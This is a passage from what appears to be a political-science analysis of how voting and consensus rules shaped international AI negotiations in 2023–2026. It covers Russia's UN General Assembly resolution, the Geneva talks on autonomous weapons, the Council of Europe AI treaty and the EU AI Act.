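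The co-chairs therefore have some unusual agenda-setting power. They cannot make offers, but they can decide which of several thousand people's remarks go into the official material for the next negotiation. Anyone who wants a different starting point has to write another text.

### Russia writes another text

In the autumn, Russia proposed a draft resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. It was meant to take stock of their first year and confirm that member states backed them, according to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

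The 13-paragraph draft affirmed the UN's central role in discussing civilian AI and called for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty and respect for human rights. It also opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, according to Sputnik. The draft did not cover military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Russia and the United States had both voted against a resolution on that subject a year earlier.

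The Assembly's Second Committee, on which every member state sits, approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes, citing the UN press release, gives 47 abstentions and dates the vote to 25 November. Russian accounts give 42 abstentions, and Russia's UN mission dates the vote to 24 November, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports. The mission is probably right about the date, because Sputnik reported the result at 04:49 GMT on the 25th, which was 23:49 on the 24th in New York. The UN's figure for abstentions seems more likely, because it brings the total to 183 states, the same number that voted on a text about sandstorms at that meeting. This approval was not final, and the draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

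Many of the states that voted no had supported the panel and the Dialogue from the beginning. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. EconoTimes doesn't name that process, but the review of the Compact fits the description. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The British delegate said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus.

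These complaints matter because UN negotiators often start from wording that the Assembly has already approved, which is easier to defend than something new. If Russia could get its preferred phrases into a resolution in 2026, its diplomats could cite them in 2027 and demand that other states justify departing from them. RAPSI reports that critics also accused Russia of quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and of paying too much attention to open-source technology. The Dialogue had been designed to include companies and civil society, and a resolution drafted by governments would let them interpret its results without those groups. This was also a substantive issue for the EU, which had fought to include them.

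The Americans had a different complaint. They said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches when it ought to treat them equally.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, rejected the procedural objections. He said the draft did not create a parallel process and that his team had removed the most problematic passages and accepted proposals from several regional groups. He argued that opponents really disliked the text's priorities, which were help for developing countries and concern that a few companies and states control the technology. Cuba defended the draft on similar grounds, saying developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating, using and writing the rules for AI.

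Both accounts are probably partly true. Western governments are not keen to promise technology transfer, and the present US government is hostile to UN work on AI in general. But help for developing countries had not prevented agreement before. In 2024 the Assembly adopted, with US support, a Chinese-sponsored resolution that urged wealthy nations to close the gap in access to AI, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. The list of sponsors cannot have helped either, since few European governments would be eager to vote for a Russian text backed by Belarus and North Korea while the war in Ukraine continued, whatever its content.

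Some of Russia's support was also lukewarm. Mexico voted for the draft but called on members to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue, a position close to the Europeans'. The text repeatedly expressed concern for developing countries, but Zambia abstained because poorer countries still had no secured funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

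The vote count does not support Chumakov's claim that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments. Counting abstentions, 104 states declined to vote for the draft and 79 voted for it. Even if all 79 had belonged to the G77, at least 55 of the group's 134 members would have withheld their support. Brazil, India and China voted with the winning side and the United States was on the losing side, so the vote did not divide states with advanced AI industries from those without them.

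### Winning a majority and winning everyone

Spain and Costa Rica, which drafted resolution 79/325, wanted nobody to object, so they had to consider the least willing government. Russia needed only more yes votes than no votes. A tie would have counted as a defeat, but producing one would have required eleven of Russia's supporters to switch sides or 22 of the abstaining states to vote no. The states that mattered were therefore ones like Mexico and Zambia. Once they supported Russia or at least did not oppose it, Russia had little reason to make further concessions to the EU.

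Russia reportedly gave up its most disputed passages but kept the language on development that appealed to the middle of the Assembly, as a drafter would under majority rule in the setter model. It did not have the setter's full power, since any member could have proposed amendments. At the same meeting, one group of states tried to amend a draft on trade and lost by 110 votes to 50.

A resolution passed this way is worth less, because the Assembly can only recommend and much of a resolution's value comes from the number of states prepared to support it. In February, 117 states voted to appoint the panel. In November, about 60 more states voted, but a text supporting the same panel got 38 fewer votes in favor. Russia said it had not meant to split the consensus on AI, but the vote showed that 57 governments did not accept the text's wording. They are unlikely to treat that wording as agreed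 when the Compact comes up for review.

### What the vote replaces

In the bargaining models, a proposal that passes replaces the status quo, but a General Assembly resolution replaces it only in some respects.

The models work well for the UN's own institutions. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's first 40 members. The United States opposed the appointments but could not block them, because it had one vote and no veto. The Assembly can extend or change the panel's mandate, or abolish the panel, by the same kind of vote.

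An Assembly vote leaves the status quo in place for the companies that build frontier AI and the governments that oversee them. Suppose that, on the 0–100 scale of strictness, a country with leading AI companies has rules at 10 and wants to keep them there. The Assembly could recommend rules at 60 by 190 votes to 1, and the country's rules would still be at 10. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a larger majority than necessary has no additional effect, but in the Assembly it may add some political pressure.

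The same limit applies to information. The panel can collect published research without any government's permission, but it has no right to see a company's unpublished test results. If developers stop publishing, the panel's reports will get worse, and the Assembly can do little about it.

Money is a partial exception, because the UN Charter lets the Assembly set the budget by a two-thirds majority and divide the cost among all members, including those that voted against it. A state that falls two full years behind on its contributions can lose its vote. Supporters of the panel and the Dialogue could therefore make reluctant states help pay for them if they won two thirds of the votes. They did not do this in 2025, when the UN created both bodies without new money from the regular budget, and Zambia's complaint a year later suggests that the poorest countries have felt the effects.

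A UN text can make later ones easier to justify. The Compact contained a promise, resolution 79/325 turned it into two institutions, and Russia cited both texts as the basis for its own draft. None of the three obliged anyone to test an AI system, but without the Compact there would probably have been no panel for the United States to vote against. It can therefore make sense for diplomats to draft or oppose a text that changes nothing immediately.

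When members review the Compact, they can do more than add another recommendation. Oweke writes that they could let the Dialogue negotiate an outcome, begin work on an international legal instrument on AI, or close the new institutions if they decide these are not working. Camelli and de Mooij want the first two Dialogues to prepare a "roadmap" that governments could negotiate, with an annex on common methods for testing frontier systems. A majority could start any of these negotiations over American objections.

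## What does a consensus rule do to a negotiation? The talks on autonomous weapons

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so no majority, however large, can start treaty negotiations under it. In November 2026, most of the parties wanted to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Russia did not, so the parties agreed to two more years of talks on a document that may not be legally binding.

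Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. These weapons are a separate subject from frontier AI, and the Turkish broadcaster A News points out that some of them do not use AI at all. But the talks on them are the clearest test of a formal veto in the AI field. The majority's wishes are on record because most of the same governments had voted on nearly the same question in the UN General Assembly a month earlier. People close to the talks also described the successive drafts, and their accounts show what the objectors removed.

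### Thirteen years of preparation

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held three informal meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then created a formal expert group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the review conference in December 2021, a majority wanted to start negotiating a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference instead gave the experts ten days in 2022 to work on "possible measures".

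In 2023 the parties gave the experts a more specific task, which was to draft the elements of an instrument within three years. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. Meanwhile, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

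Support for negotiations grew around the chair's text. In September 2025 Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland drafted a joint statement supporting the text and a move towards negotiations (United Nations, 2025). More than 40 states joined, and the United Nations lists France, Germany and Italy among them. The annual meeting that received the statement lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its membership.

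The experts adopted their final report by consensus that month. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also reports that Russia, the United States and others had removed references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and whether a system is predictable and explainable. According to RBC-Ukraine (2026), the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours amending the draft, and also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The consensus rule had therefore weakened the report before it reached the November conference.

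### Five days and a night in Geneva

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) brought a proposal to negotiate a binding instrument to the Seventh Review Conference. A group of 50 states had suggested a timetable in October, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. France, Germany and Italy belonged to that group, but the United Kingdom did not back it.

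The United States resisted a treaty and wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, though it told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons, according to the Russian news site The Insider (2026). The European Union supported an "ambitious negotiating mandate" without insisting that the result be binding, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

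On Monday, 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the EU and civil society groups, join the debate. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the objection blocked the agenda and halted the meeting before noon. Russia's representative nevertheless promised the president his country's "full, positive and constructive support". Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks, while campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

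The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, moved the discussion into informal consultations, and much of the week's work took place behind closed doors. Russia's objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Several states that had not joined the convention lost access to the negotiations, and Egypt's delegation shouted at the president about this on the final day. The parties never held the formal review of the convention, which was the nominal purpose of the conference.

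Procedural disputes also use up time, which helps whoever minds failure least. If a conference has a fixed closing date, supporters of a text must either make concessions or leave without an agreement.

Magnus Løvold published a detailed account of the drafts, and the table follows its sequence. Løvold works for the advocacy funder Lex International and therefore has a stake in the subject.

| When | Task under discussion |
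|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
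| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference ran through Friday night and ended shortly before five in the morning. HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, which draws on AFP reports, describes delegates huddling around Russia's representative during what was meant to be a short break. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

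### What the words leave open

The verb "elaborate" allows Russia to say that it never agreed to negotiate a treaty. The majority had already accepted this verb in the 2021 mandate, which a United Nations (2022) document reproduces. But the task itself has changed. In 2021 the experts were to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 they were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they are to elaborate "an instrument". Reluctant states have thus given some ground with each new mandate, about every two or three years.

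"By consensus" means that any party in the expert group can block any sentence during 2027 and 2028, and can object again when the parties meet to consider the result.

"An instrument" could be a protocol that binds the states accepting it, a political declaration, or a mix of the two. The experts will recommend a legal form in 2028, so the question that divided the conference will return under the same decision rule. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the path to a binding instrument is "still open", according to A News.

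Because the mandate omits the words "prohibitions and restrictions", the experts have no instruction to ban or limit anything. Their subject is how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, so a document that merely restated existing law could fulfil the mandate.

### Who blocked it?

Published accounts agree that Russia objected most openly, but disagree about how much other countries contributed. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of acting in bad faith and said the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States both got what they wanted. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, also lists Israel among the opponents. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer,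 said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. The UN's draft report names no government as responsible.

The European positions are less clear. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, lists France and Germany among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet both had called for a strict negotiating mandate in October, and the same article lists European states among those supporting or open to a new protocol. Inshe TV (2026), a Ukrainian outlet relaying Euronews, reports that France proposed combining binding and non-binding measures, which may explain the discrepancy.

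Most of these accounts can be true at once, because under consensus one objector can block a text. In an invented example on the earlier 0–100 scale, the no-deal outcome is 0, and Russia would like rules at 10, the United States at 25 and the majority at 70. Russia will accept anything up to 20 and the United States anything up to 50, so the strictest possible agreement is 20. The American veto makes no difference to that result, and American diplomats can sincerely search for a compromise. But if Russia dropped its objections, the United States could still block anything stricter than 50.

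The most the United States would have accepted is unknown, but there are signs that it would not have accepted a binding mandate. It had helped to cut the September report, proposed a non-binding instrument, and voted in New York against a resolution that called for negotiations. Russia probably determined the final wording, but the United States would probably have blocked a treaty mandate if Russia had not.

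### The vote in New York

That resolution came before the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in October 2026. The committee approved it by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Under the consensus rule in Geneva, any one of those five states could block the start of the negotiations that the 163 had called for.

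Diplomacy seldom allows a closer comparison of two decision rules, but the two cases also differed in other ways. The Assembly can only recommend, so a government risks little by voting yes there, whereas a decision in Geneva would have started work on rules that might restrict that government's own weapons. The resolution also left the deadline and form of an agreement to the Geneva conference, and states often agree on a principle before discovering that they disagree about the details.

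Membership also differed. All 193 UN members can vote in New York, but some of the 163 had no say in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots (2026), the campaign for a treaty, counted 66 parties in favour of negotiations by August, and 70 had declared their support by September. During the conference, it counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty. Under a simple-majority rule, the convention's parties would therefore almost certainly have launched negotiations. If all 95 countries were parties, they would also have exceeded a two-thirds threshold of 86.

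The First Committee recorded each state's vote, while much of the bargaining in Geneva took place in private. China and Iran abstained in New York but sounded open to a protocol a month later. They may have changed their minds or found it easy to sound helpful when Russia was certain to object. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations described China's position to AFP as "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

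These differences probably make the gap between the two forums larger than the consensus rule alone would. They cannot explain all of it, because a majority of the parties had said they were ready to negotiate before they arrived.

Repeated votes have put a little pressure on the objectors but have not persuaded them. In December 2024, a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, and the United States did not vote against it. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, according to the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) explains that the 2025 text asked the Geneva experts to complete their draft elements with a view to future negotiations. The 2026 text called for negotiations and lost almost no support, but by then the United States had moved into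 opposition.

### The least willing state and the chair

Veto-player theory predicts that a consensus agreement will go no further than the least willing participant will accept. The last night in Geneva largely fits this prediction. Stronger drafts failed one after another, and the conference reached agreement once it had removed the words Russia objected to.

If the text Russia accepted were the only evidence of the most it would accept, the argument would be circular, as Ganghof warned. But before the final night, Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, had said that it was "premature" to develop restrictive or prohibitive measures. The majority then gave up two phrases, including "prohibitions and restrictions".

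Russia might have accepted stronger wording than "elaborate", in which case the majority conceded more than it had to. A delegation that claims to lack instructions may be telling the truth or bargaining, and the other delegations could not easily check at three in the morning.

Russia's reasons for accepting anything are also not obvious. The experts' mandate was about to expire, so a complete failure would have left the convention with no talks on the subject. Stop Killer Robots had identified the General Assembly as a possible forum if the parties could not agree. Russia has only one vote there, whereas the new mandate keeps the discussion for two more years in a forum where it has a veto. On Friday Løvold told AFP that the draft looked designed to do this.

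The majority had its own reason to avoid failure. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," Meyer told journalists. In the Romer–Rosenthal model, voters who fear the no-deal outcome accept an offer they dislike. The majority in Geneva was in a similar position, even though it was the side asking for change. Russia only had to wait for the majority to lower its demands.

The chair of the expert group, In den Bosch, had more influence than this account of the final night suggests. His rolling text gave governments that agreed in principle something specific to support. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, his phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" won backing from Brazil and Ireland but also from Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Human control and judgement remained in the report that everyone accepted in September, which is an achievement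 under a rule that allows any state to strike out a word. He could not save the provisions on predictability or ethics.

Thöni's main contribution was to keep the conference going. He moved the talks into an informal format, which allowed delegates to work while Russia was blocking the agenda. But the change also excluded observers from many discussions, which was much of what Russia had demanded. The published accounts do not establish who wrote each overnight draft, so it is hard to say whether another president would have obtained a better text. If the theory is right, another president probably would not have, because under consensus the text depends much less on who drafts it than on what the most reluctant state will accept.

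### Keeping the military powers inside

The best argument for consensus is that rules on weapons achieve little without the states that build and use them. At a conference in Vienna in 2024, ministers who supported a treaty warned that key powers are so influential that concrete action is difficult without them, according to Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024). Even a protocol adopted by majority vote would not have bound Russia or the United States unless they joined. Consensus also gives governments less reason to stay away, because the others cannot outvote them.

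Consensus has produced some results. In 1995 the parties agreed to restrict blinding lasers, then a new military technology. In September 2026, all 128 parties accepted a common description of lethal autonomous weapons and the principle that the law requires human control. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards possible treaty talks. The General Assembly could have adopted stronger language, but the United States and Russia would not have consented to it.

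Critics reply that the military powers take part in the talks without accepting any new limits. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), again citing the Guardian, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is slightly too harsh, since the parties adopted a protocol on clearing leftover explosives in 2003. But states that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions had to negotiate those bans outside the convention. Delay also favours the objectors if armies come to depend on autonomous weapons before the talks finish.

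The case for consensus therefore depends on whether reluctant powers become more willing to accept limits the longer they take part. The record since 2013 supports this only modestly. The experts' mandate has become more ambitious, but the United States now votes against a call for negotiations that most of its allies support, and Russia still refuses to accept the word "negotiate".

A different decision rule might also have achieved less than the critics hope. One European diplomat told the Guardian that there had been no real political will to regulate these weapons, or at least not enough to match the urgency. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, quotes Meyer as saying that "diplomats are very slow." If the majority takes the subject to the General Assembly, it will find out how many of the 163 governments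 that called for negotiations are prepared to sign a treaty without Russia and the United States.

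## Who can block an AI agreement without a formal veto?

A state with no vote in a negotiation can still defeat the negotiation's purpose by refusing to join an agreement that would achieve little without it. The United States is in this position in talks on frontier AI, as is China to a lesser degree. Russia needed the consensus rule to weaken the Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, but the United States can weaken an AI agreement by declining to join, whatever text other governments adopt.

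How much the others lose depends on what the agreement is for. Suppose testing every frontier system before release would be worth 100 points to the governments that want it, and running the scheme would cost them 30 points. If the missing state hosts a tenth of frontier development, the scheme is still worth 90 and the others should go ahead. If it hosts three quarters, the scheme is worth 25, less than it costs to run, and they are better off without it. The missing state has a de facto veto only in the second case.

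If an agreement aims to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, developers in one small country can defeat it by publishing that capability. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and it gives a de facto veto to any state whose developers could do so.

Staying out of an agreement protects a state less than a formal veto would. The other states may decide that a partial agreement is worth having, and some of their rules will affect outsiders, as EU law does.

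### How concentrated frontier AI is

Nolan estimates that the United States and China together hold roughly 90 percent of AI computing infrastructure, but the American share is much larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, puts it at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at about 15 percent. These figures are approximate because the study covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total capacity.

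Spending figures are harder to compare. Chatham House cites $110 billion of private AI investment in the United States and a forecast of $98 billion for China in 2025. The Chinese figure apparently includes public money, so the gap in private investment is probably wider than it looks. Chatham House also cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. That estimate was soon out of date. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the higher figure for those four companies alone.

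The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan and the Netherlands could therefore seriously weaken an agreement on chips by staying out of it. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch government tightened its export controls in 2023 under American pressure. As long as both stay close to the United States, their power to block an agreement adds little to American power to do so.

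Open-weight systems can reduce American leverage over an AI agreement. Their developers publish the model weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 system this way in January 2025, which let people use and modify it even in countries that could not have trained it. A government with a good alternative has less to fear from losing access to American systems, and can more easily support rules that Washington dislikes. It still needs chips to serve millions of users, though, and companies may keep their best systems private.

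Open weights give more states an effective veto over rules against dangerous capabilities. If developers in one country published the weights of a system that helped people make biological weapons, that country could not recall the copies by signing an agreement later. China can therefore wreck such an agreement even with 15 percent of the computing power, and so could France if Mistral, its leading developer, reached the frontier. The number of such states should stay small as long as training the most capable systems remains expensive.

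### A treaty written around a non-member

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its members negotiated the text between 2022 and 2024 with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan but not China (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The non-member states had no vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based on seven interviews, finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks.

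The Commission spoke for 27 of the 46 members, enough to defeat any text that needed two thirds of the votes. It also controlled the timing. According to Hoxtell, its officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. The rules gave the Americans no comparable power, but they could offer or withhold their signature.

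According to AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention admitted only potential future signatories. The United States, an observer, could therefore help write a treaty it had no right to vote on. Civil society groups were also observers, but they could attend only the plenary sessions, not the drafting. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), by three critics of the decision, says the committee closed the drafting "at the urging of non-Member States". Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*, citing Euractiv, attributes the proposal to the US government.

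Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Hoxtell reports that officials wanted to work faster and speak more frankly after a series of leaks. The Commission favoured an open process at first but gave way when some EU governments sided with the Americans and the British. No account reports that Washington threatened to leave over this.

The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty if it covered private companies, according to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by the law firm Akin Gump. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let each state exempt its own. The United States would accept binding rules only for public authorities and for companies working on their behalf. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty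 faces US corporate exemption* describes the talks as close to collapse.

Article 3 of the final text, as published by the Council of Europe, requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other measures, and it must declare which. Hoxtell calls this an opt-in because a state applies the full obligations to these companies only if it chooses to. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, a post on the political science blog The Loop, calls it an opt-out because a state can avoid those obligations but must still take other measures. According to both, the EU compromised to keep the United States in.

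The Americans did not win everything. According to Hoxtell, they wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on those uses. The EU insisted on an exemption and got it.

| Feature of the treaty | Who wanted it | Was it the price of American participation? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of how to treat private companies | United States, Canada, Israel, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes, all five threatened not to sign |
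| Drafting by states only | United States and United Kingdom, with some EU governments | Perhaps, but no account reports a threat |
| General principles instead of detailed duties | United States, Commission and many EU governments | Probably not, since both sides wanted it |
| Exemption for national security | EU | No, the United States opposed it |

### What the concession bought

All five governments that had threatened to stay out signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Uruguay is the only other non-member of the Council of Europe to have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa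 Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations but have not signed.

None of the five has ratified the treaty. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) and is the only party on the Dutch list to have done so. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so four more are needed, including at least three from member states. An American refusal to ratify cannot stop the treaty from entering into force, but it does leave the leading developers outside it.

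The concession secured an American signature, but the United States has not ratified the treaty and so is not bound by it. Hoxtell considers ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump. It is also unclear what the United States would have done about companies if it had ratified, because a state can wait until ratification to declare its choice. Overheid.nl lists declarations only from Norway, which will apply the treaty's obligations to companies; Ukraine, which chose other measures; and the EU, which will rely on its AI Act.

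The concession changed little for the EU, because the AI Act already covered companies in its market. It matters more in countries such as Canada and Japan, where the treaty might otherwise have required rules for companies. But those governments had threatened not to sign such a treaty, so refusing the concession might have protected nobody there. The Europeans also could not have known when they settled the text in March 2024 who would be US president when it was time to ratify it.

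### One government short of a block

In the negotiations on the AI Act, three large EU governments came close to having a formal veto. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other companies build products. In November 2023, near the end of the talks, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing these duties and proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, initially without sanctions. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers.

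A qualified majority in the Council of the EU required at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Germany had about 19 percent of the population, France 15 and Italy 13, so the other 24 governments represented only about 53 percent. But blocking a decision also required at least four governments, so the 24 could still have outvoted the three. Any fourth government, even Malta's, could have completed the block by abstaining.

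Parliament could reject the law too, so neither side could get its preferred text without the other's agreement. The compromise of December 2023 requires all developers of general-purpose systems to provide technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source systems. Developers whose systems pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold few systems had passed at the time.

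Chatham House writes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements. That is accurate but incomplete. The duties are binding and carry fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, so the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had asked for. Parliament's veto is probably much of the reason.

The threat of a block faded in January 2024, when Germany announced it would support the text. France and Italy represented only about 28 percent of the EU population, and to block it they would have needed at least two more governments with another 7 percent between them. On 2 February, the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the compromise, a unanimous result that doesn't show the bargaining behind it.

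In 2023, a failure to agree would have meant no AI Act. Once the Act was in force, failure to agree meant that its duties would apply on schedule, so governments that wanted lighter rules needed a proposal from the Commission, a qualified majority and the consent of Parliament. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

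France and Germany had called for a delay, but so had governments outside the 2023 group, including Sweden's, whose prime minister had urged a pause that June. The proposal was also mainly about a different part of the law. For general-purpose systems, most major companies had by then agreed to follow a voluntary code of practice that helps them show they comply with the Act. The code somewhat resembles what France, Germany and Italy had wanted, but companies that reject it must still obey the law. The 2025 changes are therefore better evidence of a broad European turn towards lighter rules than of a lasting three-country veto coalition.

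### Parliaments and courts at home

American negotiators told the Europeans that the United States could join the convention only if it did not have to regulate companies. According to Hoxtell, this reflected real limits on what the president could do without Congress. In his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, Robert Putnam called this kind of bargaining a "two-level game". At Level I, negotiators from different governments try to agree on a text. At Level II, each needs approval at home, whether from a legislature, a ministry or a coalition partner. A party's win set contains all the texts that would get this approval, and an agreement is possible only where the parties' win sets overlap.

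A small win set makes failure more likely, but it can also help a negotiator. If the other side believes that the negotiator's side can only approve a weak text, it has to offer one or give up on a deal. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. In the talks on the convention, the Americans benefited from it on private companies, and the Commission did so on national security because EU governments had given it no mandate to include that subject. But every negotiator has an incentive to exaggerate their domestic constraints.

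The way a country approves an agreement can matter as much as what its leader wants. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one when all 100 are there. Congress can also approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in each house, although a filibuster may raise the Senate requirement to 60 votes. In other cases, the president concludes an executive agreement alone.

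Suppose the no-deal outcome is 10 on the earlier scale of strictness, and a foreign government that prefers 70 makes the offer. The president prefers 50, and the median legislator in each house prefers 30. The senator whose vote would complete a two-thirds majority prefers 15.

| Route to American approval | Who must agree besides the president | Strictest text that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the Senate | 20 |
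| Agreement approved by legislation | A majority in each house | 50 |
| Executive agreement | Nobody | 70 |

The president would accept anything up to 90, so in the last row the foreign government gets the agreement it most wants. But the table overstates the value of executive agreements. A president who acts alone can promise only what existing law allows, which may cover how federal agencies use AI but not how companies must test their systems. A successor can also withdraw the promise. President Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, President Trump left it, President Biden rejoined, and Trump withdrew again.

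Treaties sometimes fail in the US Senate even when most senators support them. In 2012, a convention on the rights of people with disabilities received 61 votes to 38, five short of the two thirds it needed. But in 2006 the Senate approved the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, although the United States was not a member of that organisation. A treaty on AI that required few changes to American law might therefore have a chance under a president who wanted it.

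Putnam distinguishes governments that choose to break an agreement from those that can't get it approved at home, which he calls involuntary defection. The US signature on the AI convention fits neither case exactly, because President Biden's government signed the text and the main obstacle now is that his successor does not want it. The effect on the other signatories is the same, and it gives them a reason to trust the next American promise less.

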